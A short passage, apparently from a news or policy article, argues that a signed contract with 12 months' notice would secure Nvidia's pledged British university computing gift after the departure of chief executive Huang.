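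These safeguards would help Nvidia's British gift most, because its contracts were still open in October. If Nvidia promised 12 months' notice before withdrawing, researchers would be guaranteed another $50 million of computing and most projects could finish. Huang, who announced both of Nvidia's October pledges, had left by 19 November, when the company was still looking for a successor. Nothing suggests that Nvidia will withdraw, but a signed contract with the universities would bind the next chief executive more firmly than a press release.
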